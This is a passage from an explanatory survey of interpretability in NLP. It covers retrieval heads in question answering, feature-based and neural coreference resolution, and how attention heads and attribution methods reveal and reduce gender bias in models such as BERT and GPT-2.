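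Shortened questions are also subject to hindsight bias, since the program keeps only deletions that happen to preserve the answer. Feng and colleagues used the same Broncos question as De Cao and colleagues, and their program deleted "Broncos" first. The model's confidence stayed around 0.9, so by the deletion test the team's name didn't matter. A better test might be to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers". If the answer then changed to San Jose State, the name would clearly influence the answer, even though the model can guess correctly without it.

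Deletion scores can also change abruptly as a question gets shorter. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program removed one unimportant word.

### Retrieval heads

The large models people now use to answer questions about documents write their answers instead of selecting a span. Much of the recent work on how they do this concerns retrieval heads. *DySCO* (2026) describes these as attention heads that focus on an earlier occurrence of a token in the text when the model writes that same token. They make up less than 5% of all heads. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), researchers find them by hiding an answer in a long irrelevant text and recording which heads attend to it as the model copies it.

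*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for heads that connect the question to the answer, and chose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These heads mostly match words, attending to whatever comes right after a token of the question in the text. Switching off all 16 lowered the model's score on long texts from 82.5 to 54.4, while switching off 16 random heads from the same layers typically left it at 79.3. The model therefore depends on these heads, and their matching resembles the word-overlap features of the SQuAD regression.

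When a question required following a chain of five statements, matching words led the heads to the first but not the rest. The model's score on such questions rose from 35.8 to 98.8 when it was given all five, so the failure was in finding the statements rather than combining them. The matching isn't purely literal, though. On a test where the question shares no words with the relevant sentence, selecting text with these heads scored 34.8, compared with 9.0 for an ordinary keyword search.

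Retrieval heads also matter for other tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items in a text by listing them. Removing retrieval heads raised the rate at which Qwen and Gemma models failed to find the next item by 60 and 80 percentage points, respectively. Removing random heads raised it by 10 points or less. No fixed list of heads fully describes retrieval, though. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads that do the copying change from one generated token to the next, and that other heads cannot replace the ones active at a given step.

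A model may also answer from memory instead of from the text. To separate the two, Basu, Morariu and colleagues altered the facts in passages (*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, 2025). If a passage places Seattle's Space Needle in New York, the answer "New York" must come from the passage. In Vicuna, Llama 3 and Phi-3, replacing the outputs of about ten attention heads with outputs from an unrelated text reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to below 5%. Disrupting answers from memory required replacing the outputs of more than 30 heads.

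In each model, at least one of the heads for answering from the passage focused sharply on the answer's location. Basu and colleagues used one such head to show users which sentence an answer came from, and it was more accurate than gradients or asking the model for its source. However, the head also attended strongly to that location when the passage had something unusable, such as a dash, in place of the answer and the model answered from memory. For example, the head attended to the dash while the model answered "Seattle", so a user who trusted the highlighting would think the answer came from the passage.

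## Coreference resolution: linking mentions of the same entity

A coreference system finds the phrases in a text that refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". "She" is the paramedic if the sentence ends with "knew it was too late", and the passenger if it ends with "was already dead". Researchers call "the paramedic", "the passenger" and "she" mentions, and a mention's antecedent is the earlier mention it refers back to.

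Coreference resolution is useful for studying how input words influence a model's output because people often know which words should matter. In this example, the end of the sentence should determine the antecedent, and changing "she" to "he" should make no difference.

### Distance, matching words and gender

Older systems used hand-picked clues. Two mentions are more likely to refer to the same entity if they are close to each other, share a word, or agree in gender and number. Some systems, such as Bengtson and Roth's from 2008, made a separate yes-or-no decision about each pair of mentions. *Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution* (Durrett and Klein, 2013) instead compares a mention's possible antecedents with each other. Its model adds up the weights of each candidate's features and turns the scores into probabilities, as the SQuAD regression does. The options always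 include having no antecedent.

Their basic system has 418,704 features, which a program generates from 16 templates, such as the antecedent's main word, the word after it and the number of mentions in between. Most features also come in versions for each pronoun, so "the antecedent's main word is 'voters'" has its own weight when the pronoun is "they". The final system has about 3.1 million features. Some of these features use Bergsma and Lin's list of gender and number counts for English nouns, taken from web news.

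Another of Rudinger and colleagues' sentences is "The librarian helped the child pick out a book because he liked to encourage ..." The features below are real, but the values are invented.

| Feature, combined with "he" | "the librarian" | "the child" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of the noun on the list | −1.0 (female) | +0.2 (neutral) |
| Word after the antecedent | +0.7 ("helped") | +0.1 ("pick") |
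| Distance in mentions | −0.2 (three) | +0.1 (two) |
| Score | −0.5 | +0.4 |

If the no-antecedent option scores 0, the system wrongly chooses "the child". The first row causes the error, because a neutral +0.2 there would raise the score for "the librarian" to 0.7. The system's maintainers can then decide whether to correct the list or the weight.

Durrett and Klein's 2013 system apparently learned agreement in gender and other properties as many small weights, each for one property and one pronoun, rather than as a single number. Removing the pronoun-specific versions of its features lowered its score from 60.1 to 57.1, and adding handwritten rules for person, number, gender and animacy (whether something is alive) raised it only to 59.5. Adding these and other handwritten rules to the full system gave no significant improvement. Many small weights are harder to survey than one rule, but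 anyone can still look up the ones that apply to "he" and "the librarian" and add them.

### Three readable terms

Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, replaced most of these features with learned vectors. Their model considers every span of text as a possible mention. For a span x and an earlier span y, it computes

s(x, y) = s_m(x) + s_m(y) + s_c(x, y)

The first two terms score how likely each span is to be a mention, and the third scores how likely the two spans are to refer to the same thing if both are mentions. The score for having no antecedent is always 0, so the model links x to the highest-scoring earlier span only if that span's total is positive.

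An average training document has 454 words and therefore 103,285 spans, too many to compare every pair. The model discards spans of more than ten words, ranks the rest by s_m and keeps at most 0.4 spans per word, or about 180. It then compares each remaining span with up to 250 earlier spans.

Lee and colleagues call the model "relatively interpretable", and up to a point it is. Suppose the model fails to link "she" to "the paramedic". If the mention scores are 2 for "she" and −5 for "the paramedic", and the compatibility score is 1, the total is −2, and the link failed because the model did not treat "the paramedic" as a mention. If the scores are 2, 2 and −6, the total is again −2, but the link failed because the model scored the two mentions as incompatible.

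The sum gives no further explanation, because each term comes from a neural network:

s_m(x) = FFNN_m(g_x)

s_c(x, y) = FFNN_c(g_x, g_y, φ(x, y))

FFNN is a feed-forward network. The vector g_x joins the contextual vectors of the span's first and last tokens with a weighted average of the vectors of all its tokens. In a model with contextual vectors, replacing "already dead" with "too late" can change all three terms, even though both phrases lie outside the two spans. Durrett and Klein's score for one candidate has many more terms, but each corresponds to something a person can find in the text.

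φ still includes a few named features, such as the distance between the spans and whether they have the same speaker. In 2017, removing the features for distance and span width lowered F1 from 67.7 to 63.9, more than removing any other single component. But the model turns each feature into 20 learned numbers before the network combines them with everything else, so no single weight shows the effect of "three mentions apart". *Coreference Resolution without Span Representations* (2021) describes a later model with no handmade features.

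### What BERT improved

*BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Joshi, Levy and colleagues, 2019) keeps a later version of this score but uses BERT instead of the earlier network to produce its contextual vectors. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on OntoNotes, a collection of about a million words of news, conversation, web text and the New Testament. They also tested the models on GAP, a set of ambiguous pronouns and names from Wikipedia. The numbers are F1 scores, averaged for OntoNotes over three ways of comparing predicted and correct groups of mentions.

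| Contextual vectors from | OntoNotes | GAP |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| BERT-base | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT-large | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The improvement on GAP is much larger, perhaps partly because its passages are short. Joshi and colleagues had to cut OntoNotes documents into segments, and BERT's vector for a token cannot depend on words in another segment, although later steps compare spans across segments. Longer segments did not solve this, as BERT-large's score on the development set fell from 77.3 with segments of 384 tokens to 73.6 with 512.

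To learn what had improved, the researchers sorted errors by hand. In the same 15 documents, they found 93 errors for BERT-base and 74 for BERT-large. The larger model less often confused related things, such as an "Ocean Theater" and a "Marine Life Center" (7 errors instead of 12). It also made fewer errors that depended on matching words (9 instead of 15) and fewer errors with pronouns (13 instead of 17). The researchers conclude that BERT-large is "remarkably better" at distinguishing related entities, but a difference of five errors is weak evidence for that claim.

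Durrett and Klein also sorted their system's errors, but they could use its features to explain its largest weakness. When a phrase referred back to something but its main word was new to the document, the system was right only 7.9% of the time. For phrases other than pronouns, its only strong evidence for a link was a matching main word or an exact match. BERT-large still failed to connect "the Royals" with "Prince Charles and his wife Camilla", and hand sorting found 12 errors of this kind for BERT-large and 14 for BERT-base. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pretraining may need to teach models more about relations between entities. This is plausible, but they had no readable features in the model to base it on.

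### 69 features for a gain of 0.01

*Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2019) combined BERT's vectors with the kinds of clues older systems used. For each pronoun in GAP, its system chooses one of two names, or neither. The 69 added features included distances, grammatical roles, types of names and simple rules for choosing an antecedent. Some were the predictions of whole coreference systems, so not all the features were readable.

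Together, the features lowered the loss, the same measure that BERT's pretraining uses, by only 0.01. The final system's loss on the competition's test set was 0.185. If the loss would have been 0.195 without the features, they raised the typical probability of the right answer from about 82% to 83%.

The same kinds of clues are quite useful without BERT. Webster and colleagues, who created GAP, wrote a rule that favors the nearest name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun, or a name that appears in the page's title. It scored about 73, higher than Lee and colleagues' neural model. Ionita and colleagues' system scored 91.

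Distance and grammatical role may still influence the answer even if they are not separate inputs, because BERT receives the position of every token and its vectors contain a good deal of grammatical information. Similarly, one feature group in the SQuAD regression could partly substitute for another.

Alternatively, BERT may get the same pronouns right by using different information, such as who usually does what to whom. We can't tell from the 0.01 which explanation is correct. One test is to move a name further from the pronoun without changing the meaning and check whether the prediction changes. In Durrett and Klein's system, part of the answer would be in the weights for distance. With BERT, someone has to design an experiment for each clue, and any clue that nobody thinks of will go untested.

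### Head 5-4

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a separate coreference system. For each mention with an antecedent, they took the word to which the head gave the most attention as the head's prediction. Head 4 in layer 5 did best. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on OntoNotes documents cut to 128 tokens.

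| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Four simple rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

This head beats word matching by 13 points, which is striking because nobody had trained it on coreference. The rules, which check for matching words and then for agreement in number, gender and person, still do slightly better. The test is also easier than the full task, because the head doesn't have to decide whether a mention has an antecedent.

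Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, examined the pronouns' vectors. They generated over 1,800 sentences like "The person believes that the politician loves himself" and about as many with "him". "Himself" has to refer to the politician and "him" to the person, so the antecedent is the nearer noun in the first set and the farther noun in the second.

Researchers took BERT-base's final vector for the pronoun in each sentence and measured how much these vectors differed from sentence to sentence. Then they built artificial vectors by joining a fixed word vector for the pronoun to one for the antecedent, and measured the differences between those. If BERT's pronoun vectors contain information about the antecedent, the two sets of differences should be correlated. For comparison, they repeated this with the other noun in the sentence, and with a noun that wasn't in the sentence,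 in place of the antecedent.

| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" and similar | .717 | .696 | .663 |
| "Him" and similar | .726 | .715 | .691 |

The antecedent has the highest correlation in both rows, and the differences are small but consistent across samples. Merely being in the sentence adds .033 or .024 to a noun's correlation, and being the antecedent adds another .021 or .011. The pronoun's vector is a mixture that includes both nouns.

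Lepori and McCoy suggest that this sensitivity may explain why BERT does well at coreference, but neither study tests that. Both examined pretrained BERT before any fine-tuning, while Joshi and colleagues fine-tune all of BERT's parameters and add networks that could find the antecedent in some other way. The usual objections to attention weights and probes also apply. Testing whether the fine-tuned system relies on head 5-4 would require disabling that head in it and counting the new errors.

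### The surgeon and the nurse

Occupation and gender show why such influences matter. Rudinger and colleagues wrote 120 sentence templates like the one about the paramedic, covering 60 occupations, and filled them in to make the 720 test sentences known as Winogender. Each template has versions with "she", "he" and "they", and the rest of the sentence always determines whom the pronoun refers to. When ten people checked each sentence, the majority chose the intended person for 718 of the 720.

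Rudinger and colleagues tested three coreference systems from before BERT. Changing "he" to "she" changed a rule-based system's answer for 68% of sentence pairs, Durrett and Klein's system's for 28%, and a neural system's for 13%. The systems' answers were also more skewed than the statistics behind them. In the United States, 38.5% of managers were women, but only about 5% of mentions of "manager" on Bergsma and Lin's list were female, and none of the three systems treated any manager as female. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased.

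Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, independently built a similar test, WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences that each mention two of 40 occupations. They compared F1 scores when the right answer matched a gender stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse, with scores when it contradicted the stereotype. The gap averaged 21.1 points across three systems.

To try to remove it, they first replaced names in the training data with codes. They then balanced the male and female counts on the noun list (or, for the neural system, used word vectors with less gender bias), added a copy of the training data with the genders swapped, or did both. The table shows the remaining gap on the harder half of the sentences, which require world knowledge.

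| System | Original | Names replaced | Plus balanced list or vectors | Plus swapped data | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Durrett and Klein | 10.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | 26.6 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

The rule-based system is the easiest to read but has the largest gap, so readability doesn't protect a system here, just as it didn't protect against distracting sentences in question answering. But in Durrett and Klein's system, correcting one named input removed nearly the whole gap on these sentences. The neural system had also learned associations from its training text, where over 80% of the entities with gendered pronouns were male, so it needed changes to both its input and its training text.

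BERT has no noun list to correct. On GAP, the BERT-large system scored 86.9 for masculine pronouns and 83.0 for feminine ones, almost the same ratio as with ELMo. Some of this gap may come from errors in GAP's test labels. When Ionita and colleagues applied 66 corrections to those labels, 39 of them for feminine pronouns, most of the gap in their own system disappeared.

### From "nurse" to "man"

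Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, went further and asked which parts of a model carry the influence of gender. They mainly studied GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio became 13.1. They define the total effect as

total effect = ratio after the change / ratio before the change − 1

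The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The method splits it into an indirect and a direct effect. To measure a component's indirect effect, the researchers leave "nurse" in the text but give the component the value it would have had with "man", as in activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but keep the component's value from the "nurse" text.

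One test of attention heads uses texts adapted from WinoBias. One text begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model scores two endings, "was caring" (which makes "she" the nurse) and "was screaming" (the farmer). The test then changes "she" to "he" and measures how the ratio of the two scores changes. This change, called the total effect, was 0.25 in the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and 1.05 in the one with 1.6 billion, compared with 0.07 in an untrained model. These figures leave out sentences with small or negative effects, and including them lowers the results for the two trained models to 0.12 and 0.66.

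Changing only 10 of the smaller model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six were in layers 4 and 5, and one of the most influential attends directly to the stereotypical candidate. The heads also worked almost independently. In every version of GPT-2, the sum of the effects of changing each head separately was within 12% of the effect of changing them all together.

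Neurons behaved very differently. In the test with "nurse" and "man", the separate effects of the smaller model's neurons added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. A list of neurons with one score each would therefore miss nearly all of the combined effect. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects are 0.6 each, or 6 in total, but together they multiply the ratio by 110. Their effects on the difference between the two logits would add up exactly. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold with other measures, so the use of ratios is probably not the full explanation.

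They also tested BERT, and in BERT-large the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the endings but not under another. A masked model has no single obvious way to score an ending of several words, so which heads appeared to carry the influence depended on the scoring method the researchers chose. Like the findings on head 5-4, these results concern language models that were not trained for coreference.

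### Current models

Newer models still respond to gender in these tests, though not always in the same direction. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that a language model, before any further training, overestimated the share of women in nearly all of 84 occupations compared with US labor statistics. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used the grammatically easier half of WinoBias and replaced the occupations with "person". Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, still clearly favored male pronouns, and its confidence was the least reliable guide to its accuracy among the models tested. In *ProText* (2026), models added "she" to texts about a nurse and "he" to texts about a doctor when the original gave no gender. For a neutral term like "healthcare worker", they chose masculine pronouns more often.

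Results also depend on the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 16 reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. On Winogender, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no measurable lean. But three of those last six significantly preferred gender stereotypes on another test, StereoSet. Adding an explicit instruction to the Winogender prompt changed 9% to 32% of individual decisions. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that a preceding sentence with a gendered pronoun made the choice of pronoun unstable in every model tested.

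The tests themselves are becoming dated. *WinoPron* (2024) criticizes Winogender for treating forms like "he" and "him" as equivalent and for measuring bias only with masculine and feminine pronouns. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that WinoBias may be in the training data of current models, so a good score could reflect memorization.

Researchers are also using attribution to reduce the bias. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) had models fill in a masked word in WinoBias sentences and measured the gap between the stereotypical choice and its opposite. On Llama 3.2, an older method called IG² reduced the gap almost to zero, but the model then often chose a word that was neither of the two. The new method didn't have this side effect, and its gap was the smallest on one of the two models tested and the second smallest on the other. When Zhao and colleagues balanced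 the noun list in 2018, the OntoNotes score of Durrett and Klein's system fell by 0.1 points.
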